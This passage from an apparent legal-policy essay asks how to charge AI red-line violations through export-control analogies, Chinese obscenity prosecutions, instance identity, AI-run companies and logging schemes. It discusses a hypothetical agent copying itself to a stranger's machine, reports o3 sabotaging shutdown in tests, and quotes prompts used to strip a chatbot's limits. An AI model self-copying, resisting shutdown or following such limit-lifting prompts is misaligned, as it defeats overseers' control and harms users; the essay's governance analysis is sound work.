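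BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter that sets the scope of the Commerce Department's export rules, covers every American-made item wherever it is. It also covers some foreign-made items because they derive from American items or technology. That second rule is a useful precedent for extending a charge from one AI model to the models derived from it. A covered item doesn't always need an export licence, but its seller has to check.

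### Counting the controlled share

The de minimis rule exempts a foreign product if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few under the tightest restrictions, such as North Korea.

controlled share = (value of controlled American content / value of the foreign product) × 100

Suppose a Norwegian company sells a sonar set for $50,000. It contains an American processor worth $4,000, an American amplifier worth $5,000 and American cables worth $3,000. Only parts that would need a licence for the destination count. If the processor and amplifier need a licence for the buyer's country but the cables don't, the share is 9,000 / 50,000, or 18 percent, and the sale is exempt. Nearly every American item needs a licence for North Korea, so the cables would count too, and the share would rise to 24 percent,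 well over the 10 percent limit for that country.

The exporter does this calculation itself and keeps the records. If the product is technology, such as a set of designs, the exporter must also send BIS a report and wait thirty days before relying on the exemption.

Some items have no minimum share. They include American encryption technology built into foreign encryption technology, many military components in products going to China or other countries under an American arms embargo, and certain jet-engine technology "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" abroad.

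Otherwise, the rule counts only what is in the product. Technology used to design or make a machine is not part of the machine, so a machine built exactly to an American blueprint could still have a controlled share of zero.

### Products made with American technology

The foreign direct product rule fills that gap by covering certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of listed technology or software, or that are made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. For example, a Taiwanese factory might make an advanced AI chip from Japanese silicon, using one essential machine built with listed American technology. The chip contains nothing American, but BIS has jurisdiction over it anywhere in the world.

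BIS has written about a dozen versions of the foreign direct product rule, and each requires more than descent from American technology or software. They add conditions about what the item is, where it is going or who will receive it. Some versions cover items several steps removed from the American original. For example, American software can help produce factory equipment, a factory can use that equipment to make a chip, and another company can put the chip into a chipmaking machine. BIS has jurisdiction over certain such machines if they are going to China.

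### No minimum share for weapons

The State Department is stricter about items on its munitions list. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that when a listed article goes into a larger article, the larger article becomes controlled too. Exporters call this the see-through rule. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) reported that the department's guidance included a reminder that arms controls do not automatically end when an article is built into something else.

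A $2,000 military gyroscope in a $60 million airliner makes up about 0.003 percent of its value. A share that small normally wouldn't count under the de minimis rule, but it does under the see-through rule. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* explains that the see-through rule is meant to protect technology that somebody could recover by taking the finished product apart. It also mentions exceptions, including some for spacecraft.

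### What publication releases

Technology and software generally fall outside the Commerce Department's rules once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction. Posting them on an open website is enough. If Marram were an American company, putting its weights online for anyone to download would have released them from these controls, and Quayside's version would contain no controlled American content.

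One of the exceptions resembles the problem of published weights. A computer file ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame remains controlled even after someone posts it online. Like a file of weights, it is only data until someone else's machine uses it. BIS could in principle write a similar exception for the most dangerous models.

Such an exception could forbid further exports but not recall copies already abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. American free-speech law is another obstacle. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build constitutional protections into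 any licensing system either way.

### The short life of 4E091

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives the control's list number as 4E091. The control applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

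A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights made abroad by treating a data center as a factory and the weights as its product. If a Brazilian laboratory had trained a large enough closed model on advanced chips subject to American export controls, BIS would have had jurisdiction over the weights, even if no American had worked on them.

BIS also specified that the foreign-made weights under this control included those that had been fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise modified after training. The note set no minimum amount of change, so there was no need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, at least for models descended from controlled weights. If Marram had trained its model outside the United States on such chips, used enough computing power and kept the weights secret, the control would have covered both Quayside's version and the hospital's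 X-ray version, although only Quayside's had ever copied itself.

The export control did not cover open weights. Whether it covered a private fine-tune of an open model was a separate question, because publishing the original weights does not publish the fine-tuned ones.

The control never had any practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress, and that the original rule remained legally in effect. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final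 Rule* (2026) reported that BIS withdrew it in March.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule, including 4E091. Weights therefore no longer have their own control number.

### Chips instead of weights

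Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country.

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the values it processes, and is added up across chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,840 (990 × 16), so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

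Morrison Foerster describes the restriction as effectively a "see-through" provision, because it applies to covered American chips even inside a foreign-made server and allows no de minimis exemption. It also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Spain bought its chips lawfully and started renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company a year later, it would need a licence then, even if its owner had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

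This control applies to one of the inputs to a model. It can make training harder for a Chinese company, but it does not follow the resulting weights or any model derived from them. A company that needs only a few hundred chips to train a small model on a larger model's answers may also stay below the threshold.

### Is a student the direct product of its teacher?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models by collecting their answers in bulk to train the developers' own models. Using a false account can break a company's terms of service, but such a breach does not make the resulting model an export-controlled item.

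A user in Shanghai can query a model hosted in the United States without its weights leaving the country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided that they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The November rule narrows that position mainly for computing power.

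The remaining option would be to treat the student model as a foreign direct product of its teacher. The regulations define a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. There is a good argument that the student does not meet this definition, because the teacher's immediate product is text, and the student comes from a later training run with its own software, chips and usually other data.

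BIS already has jurisdiction over chips because of the equipment that made them, so an intermediate step does not always put an item outside its jurisdiction. But BIS wrote those longer chains of production into the regulations explicitly, which suggests that the word "direct" does not cover them by itself. A student model trained on a teacher model's saved answers is therefore probably not a direct product. The case for calling the student a direct product is stronger if the teacher runs throughout the training and scores each word the student writes, because the student's developer is then using the teacher to produce the student's weights.

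Even that argument would work only if the teacher were on the relevant list, and weights no longer have an entry. The 2025 rule would also have done little to extend controls from teacher to student, because it linked foreign weights to the chips that trained them, not to a teacher. The student itself had to meet the definition of 4E091, and a small one would probably have stayed below the compute threshold.

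The table shows how each mechanism would apply if a government put a closed model's weights on the appropriate control list and kept the current tests.

| Mechanism | Fine-tuned copy | Separately built student |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis | Covered if the original's share of the value is above the limit | Not covered, because it contains none of the teacher's weights |
| Foreign direct product | Probably covered, because the modifier used the weights to make it | Doubtful if trained on saved answers |
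| See-through | Covered, however small the original's share | Not covered, because the teacher's weights are not inside it |

A government that wanted to cover student models could borrow from the jet-engine provision, which applies even to technology that somebody has only "consulted". That wording would easily cover a company that consults a controlled model ten million times to train its own. It might also cover a programmer who asks the model one question while building something else, so the provision would need to set a minimum amount of use.

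A complainant would then have to prove that the student was trained on the teacher's answers and that those answers contributed materially to the result. Account logs can show that a company collected ten million answers, but not what it did with them. Provenance tests on the finished models are unreliable when the student has a different base model from the teacher's. Training records would be much better evidence, but the accused company holds them.

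The company could also say that its model picked up the teacher's habits from the public web, where people often post chatbot answers. That is plausible for small resemblances, and material freely available to the public is generally outside the Commerce Department's rules. The best test would be to train the student again without the disputed answers. If the student scored 80 on a test of hacking skill with those answers and 78 without them, they would have contributed little to that skill. If the score fell to 30, the complainant would have a strong case that the ability came from the teacher. Retraining a large model would be expensive, and only the company could easily do it.

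### What is 25 percent of a model?

The de minimis rule works for the sonar set because the set's parts have prices. BIS tells exporters to value the American content at its fair market price or, if they can't determine that, by another reliable method, such as the cost of production. For foreign software, the value of the whole product is its actual sales plus an estimate of future sales.

Suppose Marram's model has 100 billion weights and cost $200 million to train. Quayside downloaded it for nothing, trained an adapter with 100 million weights, and expects its repair service to earn $10 million over its lifetime. Marram's share of Quayside's product could then be any of these:

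| Method | Calculation | Marram's share |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | $0 / $10 million | 0% |
| Cost of production | $200 million / $10 million | 2,000% |
| Number of weights | 100 billion / 100.1 billion | 99.9% |

The second figure is absurd because one training run supplies every company that downloads the model. Dividing the cost among those companies would help, but nobody knows how many there are. Counting weights gives a sensible-looking figure for an adapter, but it would give zero for a distilled student, however much the student had learned from its teacher. It would also be hard to apply to a merged model, because when two models' weights are averaged, every number in the result comes from both.

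The main problem with the de minimis rule is its assumption that a small share of controlled content usually matters little, which a better measure of value would not fix. In Quayside's case, the adapter supplies only 0.1 percent of the weights, yet it could be the reason the model copies itself. The see-through rule has no minimum, which makes more sense for a dangerous ability, though the rule would also cover many harmless descendants.

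### Descent without misconduct

None of these rules depends on what an item has done. A foreign company needs the same licence for a controlled gyroscope that has worked perfectly for ten years as for one that has never been used. This is reasonable when the danger depends on who has the item. If states agreed that nobody may hold or transfer the weights of a model that can design a pandemic virus, even a copy in a locked safe would breach the agreement. Descent from that model would also be good evidence that a fine-tuned version is dangerous, since light fine-tuning often leaves such an ability intact.

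Descent is weaker evidence when a rule prohibits a behavior. A ban on self-copying that relied on descent alone would cover the hospital's model, which shares nearly all its weights with Quayside's but has never tried to copy itself. It would also miss an unrelated model that copies itself every night.

The first kind of error is tolerable in export law because it usually means that someone has to apply for a licence. An item's ancestry determines whether the law applies, but a person or company commits the violation, for example by shipping the item without permission. If Marram's original weights had copied themselves in tests, a type rule adapted from the missile treaties could work the same way, by requiring a permit to deploy any descendant. The hospital could probably get its permit with a few days of testing. If it deployed the model without one, it would violate the rule even though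 the model had only read X-rays.

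## Charging the deployed system

Descent from a dangerous model doesn't prove that a system has misbehaved. A charge against the deployed system is a charge against the whole product that misbehaved, which in Quayside's case includes everything from the weights to the command line. Chinese courts have recently decided two criminal cases that come close to charging a deployed system. The defendants were people, but most of the evidence was about what they had assembled.

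### AlienChat

AlienChat offered young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. Its developers began work in May 2023, connected the app to overseas language models and put it in app stores that June. China introduced interim rules for generative AI services in July, and the developers never completed the security assessment or official filing that the court said were required. Cao (2026) reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* that by April 2024, when users complained to the authorities, the app had more than 116,000 users, 24,000 of them paying. It had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

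The developers worked mainly through system prompts. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the prompts included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations. After the arrests, investigators randomly sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29 percent) as obscene. These came from 141 of the users.

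In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced two developers, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, for producing obscene material for profit. The court found that the model would not have kept producing obscene content if the developers had not repeatedly changed the prompts. It also held that the interim rules make the provider of an AI service responsible, as producer, for what the service generates.

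The defence blamed the model's weights. *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, in the South China Morning Post, reports the argument of Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, that foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies. Zhou said that technical experts had supported this, and that the client had edited the prompt only to make the characters more intelligent and responsive. But Zhou also said the prompt described explicit sexual content as "expected". A developer who didn't want the model to be so ready to talk about sex would hardly have added that.

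When the appeal opened on January 14, 2026, Zhou asked the court to hear AI experts and to order an experiment on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornography. The court adjourned to consider what expert evidence it needed. Zhou's proposed test is the wrong one, because a prompt can cause an obscene reply without guaranteeing it. A better experiment would give the same model the same users' messages twice, once with the developers' prompt and once with a plain prompt for a friendly companion. If 27 percent of the replies were obscene under the plain prompt and 29 percent under the developers', the defence would be largely right about the model. If the figures were 2 and 29 percent, the developers' prompt would be the main cause.

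After a second hearing in May, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave its final judgment on December 3. It changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. The charge had already changed twice, according to a Beijing News report, 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The police detained one developer for producing obscene material, prosecutors prosecuted the case as dissemination, and the trial court went back to production.

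The label "production" treats the app as an author, while "dissemination" treats it as a channel. The trial court had accepted that private chats with a machine did not count as dissemination, and the appeal court evidently disagreed. Under either label, the charge applied to the finished service, and the makers of the foreign models were not defendants.

### What the users typed

AlienChat's users had steered many of the conversations themselves. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had at most helped users generate pornography, and questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users. The objection matters for red lines because an AI agent nearly always acts on somebody's instructions.

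法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted a former programmer at a large game company and five others who had built a paid service for sexual chats and pictures on top of an existing model. They got around the model's limits by rewriting system prompts and writing character cards for users to choose from. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones but earned only about $24,000. The six received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

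The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users could do so only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants therefore had real control over the output. The judge who handled the case added that a base model normally comes with safety filters and is not in itself a criminal tool.

Both courts said the defendants had "trained" the AI to produce obscene material. Writing a system prompt is not training in the technical sense, so a reader who took the word literally would wrongly think the courts had condemned a model.

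Quayside would probably make the users' argument about the shipping company's order to keep the site online "whatever happens". Sun and colleagues lend this some support, because they treat a user's input as something the system processes and not as part of the system. But the order can be separate from the system without excusing it. Customers of a repair service often write emphatic instructions, and a service that responds to one by copying itself to a stranger's machine is badly built. Quayside would have a better defence if the customer had typed several pages of commands designed to defeat its safeguards.

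### Remedies that reach half a product

Italy issued its order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, mainly because of the mass collection of training data, La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reported. The order provisionally limited OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to IRIS Legal Observations.

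Twelve days later the authority offered to suspend the limit. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. Several did concern training. OpenAI had to tell people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, how it trained its algorithms on their data, and give them a way to object. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely instead on consent or legitimate interest. The other measures included an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media.

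None of the nine required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. The closest one called for a tool to correct false statements about a person, or to erase the person's data if correction was technically impossible. A company could handle many such requests by blocking answers about the person, without changing the weights.

This was a reasonable bargain for data protection. The authority used the one thing it could easily restrict, the Italian service, to change how the company treated people. The same approach would be a poor model for a red line on dangerous knowledge, because a website notice and an objection form would not protect anybody if the weights contained instructions for making a pathogen.

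Clearview AI's settlement restricted its face database but not sales of its recognition algorithm. Clearview had argued to regulators that the two were separate components and that the algorithm was neutral. But Sun and colleagues note that Clearview had trained its system on up to three billion images. They propose that training data should fall within the scope of the model, and data that a product looks up while running within the scope of the system. Under that division, the settlement covered the system's data but not whatever the model had learned from the photographs.

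That is easier to defend than it sounds when the rule is against identifying strangers, because without a database the algorithm can only compare faces that its owner supplies. But a buyer with its own large collection of photographs could rebuild the whole product.

Another problem is deciding where a system ends. In early 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok could turn a public photograph into a revealing one with a short command, and they flooded the platform X with the results, some of which showed minors, according to the University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*. A regulator could order a change to the image model, so that it refuses such requests wherever it runs. It could order that Grok stop editing photographs of real people, which would leave the same model available to other products. Or it could order X to remove the pictures, which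 would limit their spread without stopping people from making more.

A complaint against "Grok" could mean any of these, so the complainant has to specify which. The Passau researchers conclude that German law allows the prosecution of technology companies that tolerate such abuse. Prosecution for tolerating abuse fits the editing feature best, because a company that knows how people are using a feature can switch it off the same day.

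### Proving what was running

A system charge is a claim about one configuration at one time. If Quayside changed its prompt the morning after the copying, a test of today's service would test a different configuration. The complainant therefore needs a record of each part of the system as it was that night.

| What to prove | Best record | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapter | Hashes logged when the copy started | The provider of a hosted model may have replaced it |
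| System prompt | A dated copy of every version | Someone wrote the new text over the old |
| Tools, passwords and permissions | The settings, saved at each change | An administrator can alter them in minutes |
| Memory and retrieved documents | The text the model actually received | The database has changed since |
| Filters and temperature | Version numbers and values | Nobody thought they mattered |
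| The act itself | Logs from the copy and from the machine it reached | The copy, or its owner, deleted them |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of each word is. Sun and colleagues place it outside the model, and it is easy to change after deployment. A service that never copies itself at a low temperature may occasionally do so at a high one, so a test at the wrong setting could miss a violation.

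A downloaded model file is the easiest part of a deployed system to identify. AlienChat's developers used foreign models, and developers who reach a model over the internet usually have to rely on the provider to tell them which version answered. If the provider has retired that version, neither the prosecution nor the defence can rerun it.

Frequent changes also make averages misleading. AlienChat was in app stores for about ten months, and its developers rewrote the prompts repeatedly. Suppose that a third of the sampled chats took place under an early prompt, with 5 percent of them obscene, and the rest under a later prompt, with 41 percent obscene. The overall figure would still be 29 percent. This hardly matters when the charge is that two people ran an illegal business for most of a year. It matters a good deal when the charge is that a particular version crossed a red line, because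 the early version might deserve an acquittal. (How many occurrences make a breach at all is a separate question.)

The difficulty grows when several firms' agents work together. Suppose Quayside's copy could not rent a server itself, so it asked a hosting company's agent to set one up and load some files. Quayside's log would contain a request for a backup machine and the hosting company's log an ordinary order, so neither would show a model copying itself.

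Sun and colleagues allow that part of an AI system may itself be an AI system, so the complainant could charge either agent or the pair. Charging the pair seems right if neither agent could have completed the copying alone. But nobody designed the pair, and no single document describes it. The complainant would need help from both companies to match the two logs by time and account number, before any division of blame between them.

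The law could make most of this easier by requiring deployers to keep dated configurations. A 2,000-word system prompt is about 12 kilobytes, so a year of weekly versions would take up less than one megabyte. The deployer would need to store only a hash of the weights, as long as someone kept the weights themselves. If Quayside could not produce the configuration from that night, a tribunal could presume that it was the one least favorable to Quayside that fit the other evidence. Otherwise, a deployer would do better in court by keeping no records.

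Logs of what users and agents wrote are more of a problem because they can contain intimate conversations, as the evidence in the AlienChat case did, and European data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data. As a compromise, deployers of agents could keep full records of actions, such as commands and network connections, for a year or two and delete the surrounding conversation much sooner. The action records would probably be enough to prove self-copying, but they would not be enough for a rule on weapons advice, because the advice would be in the deleted conversation.

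### Only systems act, but anyone can rebuild one

Marram's file would never copy itself anywhere if it were only stored on a disk. Sun and colleagues point out that a model on its own cannot receive anything from its surroundings or affect them, and they cite a recital in the EU's AI Act which says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The best reason to charge the system is that only a system can cross a red line that prohibits something AI does. Charging the system also spares people who used the same weights harmlessly, such as the hospital with its X-rays.

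The argument works for rules about behavior, but not for a rule against possessing or publishing a model, because a person could break that rule without anyone ever running the model. It also doesn't show that the system is the right thing to repair. After the British incident, for example, a new scaffold around Mythos 5 would have been an unreliable fix, since the model kept attacking in many of the edited reruns.

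A more serious weakness is that a banned system is easy to replace. If a tribunal prohibited Quayside's repair service, someone with a saved adapter and a copy of the prompt could download Marram's weights again and relaunch the same service under a new name within hours. The order would then apply to the old service, which no longer existed.

The Yuyao group had the idea for its service in July 2024, three months after the AlienChat arrests, and launched it the following January. Nothing suggests that the two groups were connected. The Yuyao group needed about six months, so building such a service from scratch takes some effort, but closing AlienChat did not prevent a similar service from being built with a base model. The prison sentences may discourage imitators, though the Yuyao group launched before any court had ruled on AlienChat.

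A tribunal could make rebuilding harder by drafting its order carefully. An order against "the Quayside repair service" is too narrow, since a new name or a slightly different prompt would avoid it. An order against every service that uses Marram's weights is in effect a charge against the weights, and would also shut down the hospital's service. An order between these two could describe the dangerous combination, for example by prohibiting anyone from running Quayside's version of the model with a command line and unrestricted network access until tests show that it does not copy itself. This order would still apply to a new company, and to most changes to the prompt.

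Enforcement would then depend largely on how people obtain the model. If Quayside used the model through Marram's servers, Marram could close the account and watch for new customers using the same prompt and tools. But Marram published the weights, so it can't do that. The hosting companies could still look for the adapter's hash, though a trivial edit to the adapter would change it. And if somebody rebuilt the service anonymously on their own hardware, the tribunal couldn't identify anyone to serve with the order.

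## Charging an individual instance

If people can keep rebuilding a banned system, a tribunal might instead charge a single instance. Only one of Quayside's forty copies moved to a stranger's machine. Charging only that copy would leave the other thirty-nine customers with their repair service, and nobody would have to divide the blame between Marram's weights and Quayside's tools. The complainant would have to prove that this copy, and no other, gave the commands. The natural defence would be mistaken identity, and the obvious remedy would be to switch the copy off.

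### Which copy did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, the fictional agent with seventeen instances takes part in a crime that nobody can attribute to anyone. In 2030, a householder lets the agent speed up their internet connection. It consults another company's model and sends cheap open models to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it, and the cheap models stopped existing months ago.

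An instance has no equivalent of the human body, which police can usually use to identify a person because it is in one place at a time and lasts a lifetime. A single conversation may move between chips on different continents, and an instance may last for years or for a few seconds. Someone copying an instance can take only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or both of these and the whole conversation so far. Instances can also effectively merge, as when one reads the notes of five others and carries on after they stop.

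If Quayside's copy included its whole history, both instances would have the same record of planning the transfer. Convicting only the original would leave the duplicate running, but if the duplicate were convicted too, it would be punished for commands given before it started.

Whether the two are "the same AI" depends on what one wants them to share:

| What they share | Who would fall within the charge |
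|---|---|
| Base model | Everything built on Marram's original, including the hospital's version |
| Exact weights | All forty copies and the duplicate |
| History | The shipping company's copy, and the duplicate if it took the history along |
| Memory store | Every copy that reads and writes the same notes |
| Reward in training | Agents that someone trained as a team, even if their weights differ |

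A person's body, memory and motives come together, so nobody has to choose which of them identifies the accused. Copies of an AI can share weights or memory while running separately, so they can be counted as one defendant or many. A tribunal should decide which copies to charge by what caused the violation. If the cause was a false note in a shared memory store that listed outside backups as approved, the charge should cover every copy that relied on the note. If the cause was the adapter, the charge should cover everything with those weights, and it is no longer a charge against an individual instance.

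### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identification, thin and thick. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a court can penalize the right agent.

Their case for thick identity starts with a comparison to employment. When a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, because the employee knows the plan and can most easily stop it. An AI agent also makes many decisions that its owner never sees, and checking all of them would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The three authors therefore want penalties that make it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach its goals. They claim only that agents change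 course when one route becomes harder, not that agents are conscious or afraid.

Such a penalty has to fall on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets her way, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. Quayside's copies could resemble either pair. If the guilty copy's only goal was for some copy to keep the booking site online, switching off the guilty copy would not frustrate that goal, because the duplicate could continue the work.

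Evidence about real models is limited. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. The paper says this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. It might, but the added text also made the shutdown sound more final, which could explain the increase. A better test would tell an instance that it will never run again while thirty-nine identical copies continue.

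### A company run by AIs

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are.

The company's AI manager would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue tokens that give other instances limited permissions. One token might let an instance view network settings but not change them, and another might let an instance spend up to $100. Each instance would present its token whenever it acted, and the other party would check the token's signature against a public registry. An investigator could later trace an action from the token to the manager's key, and from there to the company and its human owner, which would solve the thin problem.

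The solution to the thick problem depends on resources. Agents can't do anything without computing power, and the A-corp would own or pay for it. A manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would have good reason to give them only to agents it trusted. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money. On this account, the survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals, even if nobody knew how many instances they contained. That is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and many human companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

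Any act under a valid token would count as the company's own, and the company could not argue that one instance had exceeded its authority. The instance would have no legal existence, so even this proposal, which is unusual in holding AI agents themselves liable, would not charge it.

The amount a court could take would also depend on how Quayside divided its copies among A-corps. If one A-corp with $200,000 ran all forty copies, a court could take the whole sum. If each copy had its own A-corp with $5,000, the court could take only the $5,000 held by the A-corp whose copy misbehaved. The authors expect registration and funding costs to discourage such splitting, but a legislator would probably want to forbid it.

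### Objections and replies

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* objects that AI personhood would shield large companies from liability, and compares it to setting up a subsidiary abroad. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would still lose their investment, and that courts could pursue them personally if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide fraud. Anyone who ordered the wrongdoing, or negligently built the AI that caused it, would also remain liable. This answer is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weaker for red lines, some of which are meant to prevent disasters that no company could pay for.

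Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, puts more weight on the owners. Rhee expects the risk of liability to third parties to make owners monitor AI managers closely, and would have owners keep the power to remove a manager.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks the threat of financial ruin could backfire. He warns that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate" (quoted in Pearson, *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, 2026). *How to Count AIs* responds to a similar worry, that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. The paper argues that an agent with a legal way to accumulate assets has less reason to go rogue, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping one that did. But an A-corp close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so the first argument does not answer Harari's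 objection.

Harari was responding to a bill of May 29, 2026, in which Argentina's government asked Congress to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, President Javier Milei said that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the bill still relies on people. Even its most autonomous type of company needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

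*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the A-corp's inventors, sympathizes with Milei's aim but criticizes the bill. The bill makes a company pay for harm done by its agents, but without a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, a victim may be unable to find out whose agents caused the harm. Harari also warned that personhood would open financial and political systems to AI. The article replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is between anonymous and registered agents.

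El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government decided in August to change the bill's rules on automated companies. The bill had not become law by late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) said it would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

Self-copying is a particularly hard case for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues argue that escaped weights are harmless until somebody runs them, and that an escaped agent without a well-funded A-corp would struggle to buy computing power. Quayside's duplicate didn't buy computing power, because it ran on a stranger's machine with electricity the stranger paid for.

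### What an identifier can prove

A tribunal can use tokens and logs without adopting the A-corp. A workable scheme for Quayside might look like this:

| Moment | What the log records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A new identifier, the parent instance if there is one, hashes of the weights and adapter, the customer | Quayside |
| Permission | The token, its limits and its expiry time | Whoever grants it |
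| Action | Time, command, token and result | The instance's key and the machine that receives the command |
| Hand-off to another agent | Both identifiers, the instructions and the output | Both companies |
| End | Time, reason and a saved copy of the history | The server's operator |

Marram could not issue the identifiers because it doesn't know when somebody starts a copy of a model it has published. Quayside could issue them, ideally under a company key in a public registry, so that it couldn't later deny that a copy was its own.

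In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to log every hand-off, including which developer built the agent that acted. Srinivasan wants an identifier to lead to that developer, while the A-corp's identifier would lead to the owner. If Quayside rented a finished agent from another firm, a complainant would reach a different company under each scheme.

Parts of the technology already exist. Srinivasan lists the OpenTelemetry project's common formats for recording agents' tool calls, and protocols from Google and Anthropic for communication across company boundaries. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US standards institute NIST made agent identity a research priority in February. Srinivasan thinks a law requiring companies to use such tools is still missing.

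Identifiers fail most simply when agents share accounts, as they did in the AISI tests. If all forty copies log in with the same administrator password, the log on the stranger's machine shows one account name that any of them could have used. Separate keys would narrow this to one copy, but a copy that can read its own key can take it along when it duplicates itself. The original and the duplicate would then produce identical signatures. Quayside could prevent this by keeping the keys in separate hardware that signs on a copy's behalf and never reveals them. A name that an agent gives for itself, like the build number in the FBI story, does not prove its identity.

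Hand-offs between companies are harder to trace. An agent may pick another firm's agent, which may pick a third, so that no human chose the combination. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Tracing the whole chain also requires a usable record of every hand-off. If a task passes through four hand-offs and each has a 90 percent chance of leaving such a record, the chance of a complete chain is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

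### What switching it off achieves

Suppose the identifiers work, and the tribunal correctly convicts the shipping company's copy and has it deleted. If each of Quayside's forty copies has an independent 1 percent chance of copying itself on a given night, the chance that at least one does so that night is about 33 percent. Deleting one copy lowers this to about 32 percent, and it returns to 33 percent as soon as Quayside starts a replacement for the shipping company.

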